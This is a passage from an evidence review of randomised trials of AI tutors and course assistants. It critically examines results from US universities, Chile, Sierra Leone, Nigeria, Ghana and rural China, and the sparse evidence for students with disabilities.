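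Research on AI that works directly with students is also growing faster. SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that could test cause and effect as of November, up from 20 in March, and most of the added studies are about student-facing tools. This growth weakens the argument that AI for tutors has the better evidence, though it doesn't show that student-facing tools are more effective.

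The brief's advice is still sensible for a district that already has tutors, because a tutor can ignore a bad suggestion. It is less useful to a district that must choose between human tutors for a few pupils and an AI tutor for many.

### Separating the AI's contribution from the tutor's

None of these trials compared supervised AI with the same AI working alone. The SCALE Initiative's summary nevertheless says that LearnLM's results suggest AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". To test that, a trial would need four groups. The test scores below are invented:

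| | Without a tutor | With a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 60% |
| With AI | 58% | 62% |

Here the AI adds eight points for pupils without a tutor but only two for pupils with one. Adding a tutor for pupils who already have the AI adds four points, which a school could weigh against the tutor's wages. The first LearnLM trial had every group except pupils with the AI and no tutor, and the Tutor CoPilot trial had only the two groups with tutors.

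Pupils would have to stay in one group for the whole term and then take an unassisted test that is not tied to the platform. The tutors who work with the AI should not also teach the group without it, because three of the five tutors interviewed after the LearnLM trial said they had picked up teaching ideas from the AI's drafts. If pupils are assigned individually and earlier scores explain half the variation in results, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups would take nearly 800 pupils in each.

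Schools may be unwilling to let an AI write to children unsupervised. In that case, a tutor could watch the AI-only group's conversations and block harmful or false messages, but not improve clumsy ones. Comparing this group with one whose tutors can edit freely would show how much tutors' teaching judgement adds beyond the safety check.

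## Trials in university courses

Two trials that appeared in autumn 2026 followed students through whole university terms, whereas the Harvard physics experiment covered two lessons. Students at the University of Maryland finished with lower grades when their instructors received an AI tutor built into the course, but students at 19 other universities did better on supervised exams when their instructors designed their own AI tools.

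### An assistant that few students opened

Maryland's Virtual Study Assistant ran on GPT-4o inside the university's online course system. It answered students' questions using slides, readings and other materials that the instructor had selected. Instructors could keep the default mode, which gave direct answers, or choose a tutor mode that guided students towards them.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, tested the assistant in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then chose at random which of them would get the assistant. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that 15 instructors received it, and that the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, had asked for the trial before deciding whether to offer the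 assistant to all 40,000 students. Rice also co-wrote the paper, so the university had no obvious reason to want a bad result.

Final grades were nevertheless 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses the gap was 0.29 SD, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the same-course comparison, students with the assistant also viewed fewer course pages (by 0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (by 0.51 SD). Their recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. Their homework scores were no better and possibly worse, although a chatbot that gives answers ought to help most with homework.

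The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students (those whose parents did not go to college) as for other students. Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups.

Only about 15 percent of the students who had the assistant opened it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and less than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors had the tutor mode switched on at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about tutors that withhold answers.

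### Can 15 percent of students account for the loss?

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, considers the large losses attributed to AI tutoring implausible, because a tool that students ignore should have almost no effect. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that students in most courses made essentially no use of the tool, and that one or two science or technology courses accounted for most of the use. He also objects to calling it tutoring when students mostly asked one-off questions.

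Some arithmetic supports him. If the whole loss came from the 15 percent who used the assistant, their grades must have fallen by 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That would take an average student to the bottom 1 percent of the class, often after one session. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of 6 SD, which is not credible.

This does not prove that the assistant was harmless, because its presence in a course could affect even students who never open it. Instructors might answer fewer questions because they expect the assistant to handle them, and students might take its presence as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Liu and colleagues say that readers must take the wider AI environment into account. The blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades were lower even among students who never used the assistant,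 which would be consistent with such an effect.

Differences between instructors could also account for part of the loss. Suppose instructors teaching the same course typically differ in the grades they give, with a spread of 0.4 SD. Without AI, two randomly chosen groups of 15 instructors would differ by at least 0.3 SD, about the loss across all courses, only about one time in 25. But they would differ by at least 0.15 SD about three times in ten. The same-course comparison matches subjects more closely but includes fewer instructors, so chance could affect it more.

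The fall in participation may have a similarly mundane explanation, because the number of quizzes and discussion posts a student completes online depends partly on how many the instructor sets. If an instructor moves weekly quizzes from the course website to paper, every student's recorded participation drops, whether or not they are learning less. Where online activities count towards the final grade, these differences could also affect grades.

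Liu and colleagues do not appear to have answered Bartanen directly. The abstract of their October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the same-course figure for grades. The version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference adds the weaker result for all courses. Its title also replaces "tutoring" with "access to" a tutor, a fairer description of what they tested. Neither abstract mentions the 15 percent.

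"We don't have clear findings from the study," Rice said in Palmer (2026), *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, and the university has put the wider launch on hold. That caution seems right. The trial gives Maryland no reason to expect better grades from switching the assistant on for everyone, but it is only weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students.

### Classes compared with their own past

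The other trial gave instructors much more freedom. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, worked with 42 instructors and 7,200 students in 55 classes (each class being one instructor teaching one course) between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The subjects were mostly quantitative, such as statistics, optimisation and data analytics, often with business applications.

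Each instructor first proposed an AI tool for their own course. Merely allowing ChatGPT did not qualify. The researchers then grouped the classes by subject and level and randomly chose 29 to introduce their tools immediately and 21 to wait at least a term. The remaining five classes joined later, when a course already in the trial continued under a different instructor.

With so few classes, chance could easily put the stricter markers or the weaker students in one group. Li and colleagues therefore compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose these are the average exam scores in two classes, and individual scores have an SD of 10 points:

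| | Earlier terms | Trial term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class with AI | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Class still waiting | 60 | 61 | +1 |

Comparing the changes gives an effect of 4 − 1 = 3 points, or 0.3 SD. Comparing only the trial term would attribute 13 points to the AI, but 10 of those predate its introduction.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything about a class that stays the same, such as a hard syllabus or a strict marker, and of anything that changed for everyone that term, such as a better free version of ChatGPT. It cannot remove the effect of a one-off change in a single class. If the first instructor wrote an easier exam in the trial term, the extra points would look like an effect of AI.

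Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages (0.02 to 0.51). Li and colleagues registered only the first analysis in advance, but the second is probably the better guide because the class averages include every student. For classes using AI, the individual analysis leaves out students who did not agree to share their scores, so it would overstate the gain if weaker students were less willing to share.

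The trial detected no change in engagement, but the estimate of −0.07 SD has an interval from −0.35 to 0.20, so engagement could have fallen by about a third of an SD. Instructors also measured engagement in different ways, some by attendance and others by homework completion or time on the course website.

Ratings in the universities' own course evaluations did not improve detectably either. In a separate survey, students who said the AI tools had improved the course outnumbered those who said the opposite by 16 to 1, but only 41 percent of students responded.

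### How far to trust the gain

Li and colleagues let instructors choose how to measure learning, but required them to name their measures before they knew which group they were in and to keep those measures consistent from term to term. Instructors therefore could not look at the results and then choose the exam that showed the best outcome.

A more serious concern is that an instructor normally writes the exam, and by then would know whether the class was using AI. Most of these instructors also had a stake in the outcome, because 39 of the paper's 52 authors designed AI tools for the trial. An instructor who has spent weeks building a practice-exam generator may unintentionally write an exam that resembles its questions.

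Practice was also the feature students liked best. It came up in 49 percent of the informative answers about what they had liked, and one student wanted problems "close to the ones I could expect on the exam." Students do learn from such practice, but the gain might be smaller on an exam that somebody else had written. The authors are not all enthusiasts, since they include Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial in which plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores.

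The trial covered 67 class-terms (one class in one term each), but the exam analysis uses only 44. Li and colleagues excluded ten because the instructor could not guarantee that students took the exam without AI. This is a good reason, but they adopted the rule after registering their plan, and none of the 12 versions of the analysis they report includes those ten. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the result depends on excluding them.

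Li and colleagues excluded another ten class-terms because the instructor changed or the curriculum or assessment changed substantially. They had planned these exclusions, but the comparison could still be distorted. An instructor who introduces AI may well redesign the exam at the same time, so the rule could remove more classes with AI than without it. Two further classes never properly introduced their tools, and including them hardly changes the estimate.

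It is also unclear how much of the gain came from tutoring. The researchers counted 33 kinds of AI activity in 30 classes. In 19 classes, an AI coach asked guiding questions without giving away the answer, and in 18 a tutor offered practice, exam preparation or feedback. But 25 classes had an assistant that explained course material and answered questions about matters such as deadlines. Eight had role-play, such as defending a recommendation to an executive, and eight had simulations or games. The average class combined three of these purposes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show which of them worked. The estimate of 0.26 SD is therefore for redesigning part of a course around AI, with tutoring as one element of the redesign.

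Despite these reservations, this is the stronger of the two trials. It assigned more units, used supervised exams and took account of how each instructor's students had done before. The average gain is probably somewhat below 0.26 SD, with a real possibility that it is close to zero.

### Does it matter who designs the tutor?

Li and colleagues think their result differs from Maryland's because instructors designed the tools themselves, with their own students in mind. The two trials differ in many other ways, however:

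| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | One question-answering assistant, usually set to answer directly | 33 kinds of activity, many of them withholding answers |
| Who was in charge | The university built it; instructors chose the materials and the way it replied | Instructors designed it, with technical help |
| Units assigned at random | 30 instructors | 50 classes |
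| Main outcome | Final course grade | Supervised exam without AI |
| Basis of comparison | Other instructors of the same or similar courses | Other classes, each measured against its own earlier terms |
| Result | 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower | 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher |

Neither trial can test the explanation that Li and colleagues prefer. Testing it would require giving some instructors a ready-made tutor and others the means to build their own. In Li's trial, every instructor in the AI group built a tool, so the trial compares having such a tool with waiting for one.

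The difference in who was in charge is also smaller than it looks, because Maryland's instructors could have switched on the tutor mode, though almost none kept it on. Li's instructors were volunteers willing to write a proposal and build a tool. They had video meetings every two months, workshops and a library of sample instructions, while Maryland's got how-to articles, videos and a weekly email about usage. If a university told all its instructors to design their own tutors, many might not have time to finish. Even among Li's volunteers, one never launched a tool for lack of development time.

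Other explanations are easier to check with records the universities should have. If using the assistant lowered grades at Maryland, the losses should be largest in the one or two courses where students used it most and close to zero where nobody did. If strict grading explains the lower grades, the same instructors should also have given lower grades in earlier terms. If the two trials disagree because one measured grades and the other exams, Maryland's losses should shrink or disappear on supervised exams. Li and colleagues could restore the ten excluded class-terms and check whether the gain remains.

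Low use probably does not explain the difference between the trials, at least in any simple way. Li and colleagues interviewed 25 instructors, and about half described uneven use. One found that students ignored the tool unless using it earned them bonus points or was required for class. An instructor who designs a tool can build it into an assignment, whereas Maryland left it to students to seek out its assistant. Building the tool into assignments may be the most useful thing instructors can do with their control over it, but Li and colleagues did not compare required use with optional use.

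### Three emails about how to study

Sebastian Gallegos, an economist at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, built an econometrics assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. All students in seven sections of the course could use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two experiments he ran in the second half of 2025, in which he assigned students individually instead of by class.

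Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students got three messages encouraging them to use the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm scores did not improve. Before the final, Gallegos drew new groups and sent about half of the students three emails on how to study with the assistant. The emails contained advice to work step by step, prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and an instruction to check the answers. Final exam scores rose by 0.21 SD, and the pass rate rose by 12 percentage points.

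Gallegos concludes that learning depends more on how students use an assistant than on whether they adopt it. The second experiment is encouraging, but the first is weak evidence that adoption alone has no effect. If the assistant had raised its users' scores by 0.3 SD, an 11-percentage-point increase in use would have raised the average score by only 0.03 SD. With 303 students, the margin of error was probably around 0.2 SD, so the experiment was far too small to detect such a gain.

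How the guidance worked is also unclear. It raised the share of students who reported using the assistant like a tutor by 10 percentage points. If these additional students accounted for the entire gain, each would need to have improved by about 2 SD, which is no more believable than the losses at Maryland. Some of the benefit must have come in other ways, unless chance inflated the result. Students who already used the assistant as a tutor may have used it better, or tried the suggested prompts in another chatbot.

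The emails may also have just prompted students to study. The comparison group received no emails about the final, so any effect could have come from three timely reminders of the exam rather than the advice about AI. Reminders alone can help. *Let's Chat*, a 2026 paper on large undergraduate courses, reports an experiment in which messages from a chatbot without generative AI raised final grades and led more students to use support such as tutoring.

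The pattern of gains favours Gallegos's interpretation. Step-by-step practice ought to help most with questions that require students to write out their reasoning, and the gain was concentrated in those questions, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. However, only the business students, about two-thirds of the sample, had multiple-choice questions, so a small effect on those questions would have been hard to detect.

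A university that already has a course assistant has little to lose by sending such emails. At Maryland, where students almost never asked for feedback on their own work, the emails would at least have suggested a better way to use the tool. They would have helped the 85 percent who never opened it only if they also persuaded some of those students to try it.

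## Trials in countries where teachers and materials are scarce

Researchers in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana report gains of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations from AI tutors, several times the effect of Khanmigo in Tennessee. This may be because pupils in large classes with few textbooks have more to gain from a program that answers their questions. But the tutors usually came with extra lessons, new devices or changes to how the class was run, any of which could also have raised scores.

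### Gemini in half the maths lessons

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The pupils were in grades 7 and 8 and at least 13 years old. The tutor was Guided Learning, a setting in the Gemini chatbot that favours guiding questions over answers. Half the classes, chosen at random within each school and grade, were to use it for eight weeks in late 2025. They were to do so in two of their four weekly maths periods, so the trial added no maths time to the timetable. The other classes kept their ordinary lessons.

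Teachers led every session. They introduced the topic and gave pupils an opening prompt to type, then walked around the room while pairs of pupils shared a tablet or computer. One pupil typed and the other took notes. Afterwards the class discussed the work and the teacher summed up. All the teachers had the same one-day training before they knew which of their classes would get Gemini, so differences in teacher training cannot explain the result.

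Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Google and its partner Fab AI ran the trial, but an outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial and half covered broader maths, which is a good safeguard against a test that favours the product. The estimate is imprecise, and without adjustment for starting scores it falls to 0.216 SD and is not statistically significant. Adjusting is reasonable because the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind.

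The effect also differed greatly between grades. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than those without it. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so this small loss may not be real, but there is no sign of a benefit in that grade. Google reports the result in an appendix table and does not explain it.

About 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours of use Google asked for. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) contrasts this with the 5 percent typical of voluntary educational technology. The comparison is unfair because pupils in Sierra Leone reached 12 hours by attending timetabled lessons.

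Google also estimates that completing the 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole gain to pupils who reached the target and assumes that a pupil who did 11 hours learned nothing. Google's conversion of the 0.258 SD into 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning is no more reliable than other such conversions.

### Extra English sessions in Nigeria

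De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a World Bank programme of after-school English sessions at nine public schools in Benin City. First-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, could volunteer, and 52 percent of those eligible did. The researchers drew lots to decide which volunteers would be offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. The rest got no extra sessions. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the first prompt and kept pupils on task but did not teach the lesson directly.

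The effect of assignment was 0.24 SD on a pencil-and-paper English test written for the study and 0.21 SD on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. The exam result is more impressive because the schools ran the exam independently.

However, only 422 of the 657 pupils offered the sessions (64 percent) took the final test, compared with 337 of the 671 in the comparison group (50 percent). De Simone and colleagues calculate that even the least favourable pattern of dropout would leave an English effect of 0.20 SD. That looks too optimistic. Equalising the two groups' test-taking rates would mean removing about 22 percent of the tutored test-takers, and if these were the highest scorers, the tutored group's average would fall by nearly 0.4 SD. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely. A milder correction, which gives more weight to pupils who resemble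 those who dropped out, lowers the English effect to 0.19 SD and the school exam effect to 0.13 SD.

The result also depends partly on one large school, Idia College, which accounts for about a third of the sample. Without it, the effect on the full study test, which included questions on AI and digital skills, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. The programme may have worked much better at that school. De Simone and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the loss of statistical power, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and does not usually halve it.

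The paper predicts that a full school year of sessions would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. This assumes that later hours help as much as earlier ones. The top of that range is higher than even Bloom's two SD.

### A maths tutor on WhatsApp

Rori, a tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, comes from Rising Academies, a network of schools in Ghana. It falls between an intelligent tutoring system and an LLM tutor. Pupils work through a set curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, and a pupil who struggles with a question gets a hint and then a worked solution. Rori uses language models to help it interpret what pupils type and chat with them about their goals.

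*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Rori in 11 of the network's own schools between February and August 2023. The researchers randomly assigned five schools to use Rori and six to go without. Pupils in the Rori schools borrowed a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during their study period. Their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 points for the other pupils, a difference of 0.36 SD.

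Henkel and colleagues report this result as highly significant (p < 0.001), but they calculated significance as if each of the 477 pupils had been assigned separately. Asiedu, Henkel and Horne-Robinson (2024) put the intraclass correlation in the 2023 data at 0.09 in a later registration, *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings*. With about 43 pupils per school, the design effect is 1 + 42 × 0.09 = 4.8, so the 477 pupils provide about as much information as 100 assigned separately. If the same correlation applies to the gains, the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.7 SD. About 30 percent of the pupils in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20 percent in the other schools.

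Rising Academies' staff had monitored the 2023 schools closely, so Asiedu and colleagues planned a pilot for early 2025 to test whether Rori would work without such oversight. They recruited 17 schools, including five government schools and four low-cost private ones, with about 2,500 pupils. The registry lists no results, and the researchers estimated that the pilot could reliably detect only an effect of about half an SD or more. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a much larger trial that should answer the question, with plans for 45 Ghanaian schools and about 8,100 pupils, and classes assigned at random.

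### Personalised software in rural China

In the largest of these trials, software that used AI to personalise instruction did not significantly raise pupils' achievement. In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 315 primary school classes in rural China, with 8,647 pupils, to one of three groups. One used the personalised software, another used software that did not personalise, and the third did other educational activities without software. The estimates are precise enough to rule out more than a trivial gain from the personalised software. For pupils whose starting scores were in the middle third, it may have been less effective than the non-personalised software.

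The word "AI" in the paper's title could mislead a reader in 2026, because the software adapted the material but did not hold conversations as Gemini does. Pupils in grades 4 to 6 used it for about ten weeks from April to June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to the trial's registration (Loyalka, 2021, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech*). The trial is therefore strong evidence about adaptive practice software and should be grouped with the Taipei and Rajasthan experiments on choosing exercises, but it provides little evidence about LLM tutors.

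### How much of each gain comes from the AI

| Trial | What the comparison pupils did | What else the AI group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary maths lessons | Devices, work in pairs, a four-part lesson plan | 0.26 SD |
| Nigeria | No extra sessions | Up to 18 more hours of English, computers, a supervising teacher | 0.24 SD in English |
| Ghana | A study period without Rori | An hour a week of set maths practice, phones | 0.36 SD |
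| Rural China | Software without personalisation, or other activities | Little, compared with the plain software | No significant gain |

The extra teaching time could also explain the gains in Nigeria. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher drove them, because human tutoring has little effect unless the groups are small, and these sessions averaged 30 pupils. But an ordinary after-school class on the same topics would also have given pupils 18 more hours of English, and might have produced much of the gain. The researchers suggest adding groups to later trials to separate the effect of time from that of the chatbot.

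Older research on learning software gives some reason to think that extra study time matters. Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (*Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech*, 2024) separated the technology in a Chinese programme from the study time and support that came with it, and found that the technology itself had no effect on maths scores. Huang, Mo and colleagues (*Computer Technology in Education*) pooled earlier trials in rural China and found larger effects when pupils used the software outside school hours, when it is more likely to add to their lessons than replace them.

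The same objection applies to Rori, though less strongly. Pupils in both groups had a study period, but only the Rori group had to spend an hour of it on maths. A trial that gave the other schools an hour of maths worksheets would show how much Rori adds beyond the practice itself.

The Sierra Leone trial provides the best evidence that something other than time raised scores, but the Gemini classes also had new devices, a partner to work with and lessons planned around a clear objective. Each school had a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical faults. Teaching may also have improved. In focus groups after the trial, 13 teachers described using Gemini to prepare lessons, and 12 said they had learned from it themselves. One, who had always told pupils to "put a zero", had learned the word "placeholder". If Gemini improved teachers' explanations, any resulting gain would be due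 to AI, but not to its tutoring of pupils. Many of the teachers taught classes in both groups, which would tend to hide this benefit because the comparison pupils would share it. A fairer test of the tutoring would give the comparison classes the same four-part lessons in pairs, with a good textbook in place of the tablet.

Supervision may matter as much as any of this. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) studied Khan Academy in Indian schools. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, they argue that learning platforms disappoint at scale because of how schools support their use, not because the technology is ineffective. Results may be much worse without supervision. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* cites a Chinese study in which students who took up generative AI on their own did better on homework but much worse on exams.

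A trial by Chen (2026), registered as *Learning with Machines*, will test a chatbot in eight rural middle schools. Pupils will use Doubao as a tutor for two hours a day, following six fixed steps, while the comparison group continues its usual study routine. The trial should show whether the combination of chatbot and six-step routine works, but it will have the same difficulty separating the effects of the two.

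### Connections, devices and language

Henkel and colleagues estimate that fewer than 20 percent of West Africans have a home computer and a robust internet connection, whereas about 90 percent own a mobile phone and live within reach of a 3G signal. This is the reason to use a text-based tutor such as Rori, which works on basic phones and slow networks. However, the trial used phones that the schools kept and handed out, so it did not test whether children can borrow a parent's phone in the evening, or whether they would use it for maths.

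Tutors that run on full chatbots need more infrastructure. In Nigeria, the researchers could include only schools that already had computer labs, and power cuts and lost connections still interrupted the sessions. Some pupils spent the first weeks struggling to create accounts. In Google's four focus groups in Sierra Leone, each with four or five teachers, a total of nine teachers complained about the internet or the power supply. Several relied on the trial's monitor, whom an ordinary school would not have, to get the class back online.

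Having pupils share devices in pairs halves the number a school needs, and it may help them learn, since partners can explain things to each other. But four teachers wanted a tablet for every child. Two worried about theft. Five said that Gemini, unlike a textbook, showed different questions on different screens, so when the teacher tried to discuss an example with the class, pupils protested that it wasn't the one they had.

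Reading was the most common difficulty. Eleven teachers said that pupils struggled to read Gemini's messages or write their own, and three found the replies too long. One described children calling for help "from all angles" because they could not follow the text. Pupils who read poorly at the start did not gain detectably less than better readers, though a modest difference is within the margin of error. Working in pairs may have helped, because nine teachers deliberately paired stronger pupils with weaker ones.

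Two teachers asked for spoken replies, which would avoid the reading problem but require headphones in a full classroom. Local languages might help too. One teacher saw Gemini switch to Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone, to explain the laws of indices. That is a single anecdote, and neither the Sierra Leone nor the Ghana trial compared lessons in a local language with lessons in English.

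Costs per pupil vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Henkel and colleagues put Rori at about $5 per pupil a year once a school is set up to use it. The six-week programme in Nigeria cost $48 per pupil, including teacher training, stipends and developing materials, and De Simone and colleagues estimate $124 for a full year. Both Nigerian figures exclude electricity and school buildings, and they count only the wear on the computers, not their purchase price, so the first year would cost far more at a school with no computers. Google gives no cost per pupil for Sierra Leone.

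### Stronger and weaker pupils

In both trials of general chatbots, the pupils who started ahead gained most. In Sierra Leone, the benefit rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting skill in maths. On that estimate, a pupil who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Some of this may reflect the difference between the grades, because both took the same test and the older pupils probably started with higher scores. In Nigeria, the gain on the full test was about 0.46 SD for a pupil one SD above the average on an earlier exam and 0.16 SD for one who was one SD below. Pupils from better-off homes also gained more, and De Simone and colleagues suggest that many of the poorest had hardly used a computer before.

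Girls in Nigeria gained much more than boys, but the researchers warn that one low-scoring girls' school may explain this. In Sierra Leone, the effects for girls and boys were not detectably different.

Adaptive practice software shows a different pattern. Weaker pupils gained most in the Rajasthan trial by de Barros and Ganimian (2021), *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?*, and beginners probably gained most in Taipei. In rural China, neither the weakest nor the strongest pupils benefited significantly, and the older Chinese trials that Huang and colleagues pooled found no difference by starting level.

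The most likely explanation is the difference in what pupils worked on. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, the teacher set one topic from the official curriculum for the whole class, and a chatbot could give only limited help to a pupil who had not learned the basics. One teacher in Sierra Leone said that some pupils did not know their times tables. In Rajasthan, the software could take pupils back to easier material, possibly from several grades earlier. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that the average grade 8 pupil in the districts it describes was at about a grade 4 level in maths, and that pupils in that grade ranged from a grade 2 to a grade 8 level.

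If this is right, the gap comes more from the lesson plan than from the AI, and a teacher could narrow it by giving pairs different topics, although that would make it harder to lead a class discussion afterwards. Confident readers and typists may also get more from any chatbot, whatever the topic, and the trial results cannot show which explanation is correct. The problem also occurs outside poor countries, as estimated losses with Maryland's course assistant were larger among first-generation students. The SCALE Initiative's review of research up to October 2025 found that studies able to test cause and effect had largely not examined educational equity.

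Google acknowledges that Guided Learning helped strong pupils most and wants later versions to help weaker pupils most. *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on science achievement*, by Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman, describes the next trial, planned for grades 6 to 8 at 16 campuses of City Montessori School, a private school in Lucknow, India. The trial may not reveal much about the effect on weaker pupils, because few pupils there are likely to be as far behind as those in Port Loko.

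## What is known about students with disabilities

About 15 percent of American students receive special education services, according to *The Neglected 15%*, a 2024 preprint. There is little good evidence on whether AI tutors help these students learn. Large trials seem to rarely report results by disability. The main findings from Sierra Leone and Nigeria, for instance, compare boys with girls and stronger pupils with weaker ones. Smaller studies focus on particular disabilities, but most did not assign students at random, and some tested programs that read text aloud or train attention, rather than tutors.

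### Why large trials leave the question open

In the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low did estimate the effect on pupils with a special education designation separately. These pupils made up about 27 percent of the comparison group's records, and the effect on them differed from the effect on other pupils by only 0.002 SD per term. But the margin of error for that difference was about 0.06 SD, which is larger than the average effect of 0.04 SD per term. Pupils in special education may therefore have gained nothing, or more than twice as much as their classmates.

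That estimate also combines pupils with very different needs. The district recorded dyslexia separately, for about 10 percent of the comparison group, but the paper does not report an effect for pupils with dyslexia. Some of the weakest readers were probably missing, because schools usually gave reading sessions priority over maths for pupils who were behind in both.

Even a fairly large trial provides little evidence about a single disability. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 pupils individually to two equal groups. The margin of error for the tutor's estimated effect is about 0.12 SD across the whole sample. If 150 of the pupils have a disability, the margin for them is 0.32 SD, and if 20 of those are autistic, the margin for autistic pupils is 0.88 SD. The trial could therefore miss a large benefit or considerable harm to those 20 pupils.

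Researchers who recruit pupils with one condition often exclude those who also have another. Zhang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Does artificial intelligence-supported rhythm-enhanced phonological awareness training improve early reading in children*, excluded 51 of 216 children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), nearly a quarter, because they had another condition, such as autism or an anxiety disorder. This makes a trial's results easier to interpret, but teachers also have to teach children with more than one condition.

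Low use may also affect pupils with disabilities most. In the comparison groups of the two reading-tutor trials by Robinson and colleagues, children who used the tutor were less likely to be in special education than those who never did. Staff may have decided that the tutor did not suit certain children, although the original plan was for everyone to use it. Chalkbeat reports that the researchers don't know why so many children didn't use it.

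### Teaching a skill or giving access to it

Some AI tools teach, while others give a student access to material that someone else teaches. A pupil with dyslexia who hears a word problem read aloud may solve it without becoming a better reader. For a maths lesson, that is a success. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities*, review 16 studies that include both kinds of tool:

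| Students | What the AI did | Purpose | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 with dyslexia | Read text aloud | Access | No |
| 60 with dyslexia | Gave reading exercises and feedback | Teaching | No |
| 80 with maths learning disabilities | Chose arithmetic exercises | Teaching | No |
| 12 with mild intellectual disabilities | Held conversations in English | Teaching | No |
| 71 with autism | Signalled the emotion on a person's face, through smart glasses | Access | Yes |

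If a maths test bans AI, a pupil with dyslexia could lose both the tutor and the voice that reads the questions aloud. A low score might then reflect the pupil's reading rather than their maths. A fair maths test would remove the tutor's hints but keep the reading voice, while a reading test would remove both.

### Dyslexia and other learning disabilities

An AI tutor could read questions aloud, put them in simpler words and repeat an exercise on letter sounds as often as a child needs. It could do this in private, which may matter to a child who is embarrassed to read in front of others.

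The best evidence on teaching children with dyslexia to read comes from Gharaibeh and Basulayyim's study of 60 children aged about 8 to 10 (second row of the table). Half used ChatGPT-based lessons in Arabic reading comprehension, with immediate feedback, exercises on speech sounds, and rewards. The lessons appeared to help, but the researchers did not assign the children to groups at random. In addition, any benefit could have come from the sound exercises or the rewards, neither of which requires an LLM.

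A randomised trial by Wang and Kuo (2026) found that a chatbot helped students with dyslexia solve arithmetic word problems. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026) reviews 24 randomised trials, including this one. Word problems test reading as well as arithmetic, so the chatbot may have taught the students how to solve them or just helped them understand the questions.

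The study in the table on learning disabilities in maths involved 80 eight-year-olds and used ten-minute sessions of adaptive practice over six weeks. Whole classes received the software, and there were too few classes for the researchers to separate its effect from that of the teachers.

### Attention disorders

Short tasks and immediate feedback might suit pupils with ADHD, who often find it hard to persist with repetitive practice. But a chat window might be another distraction for them.

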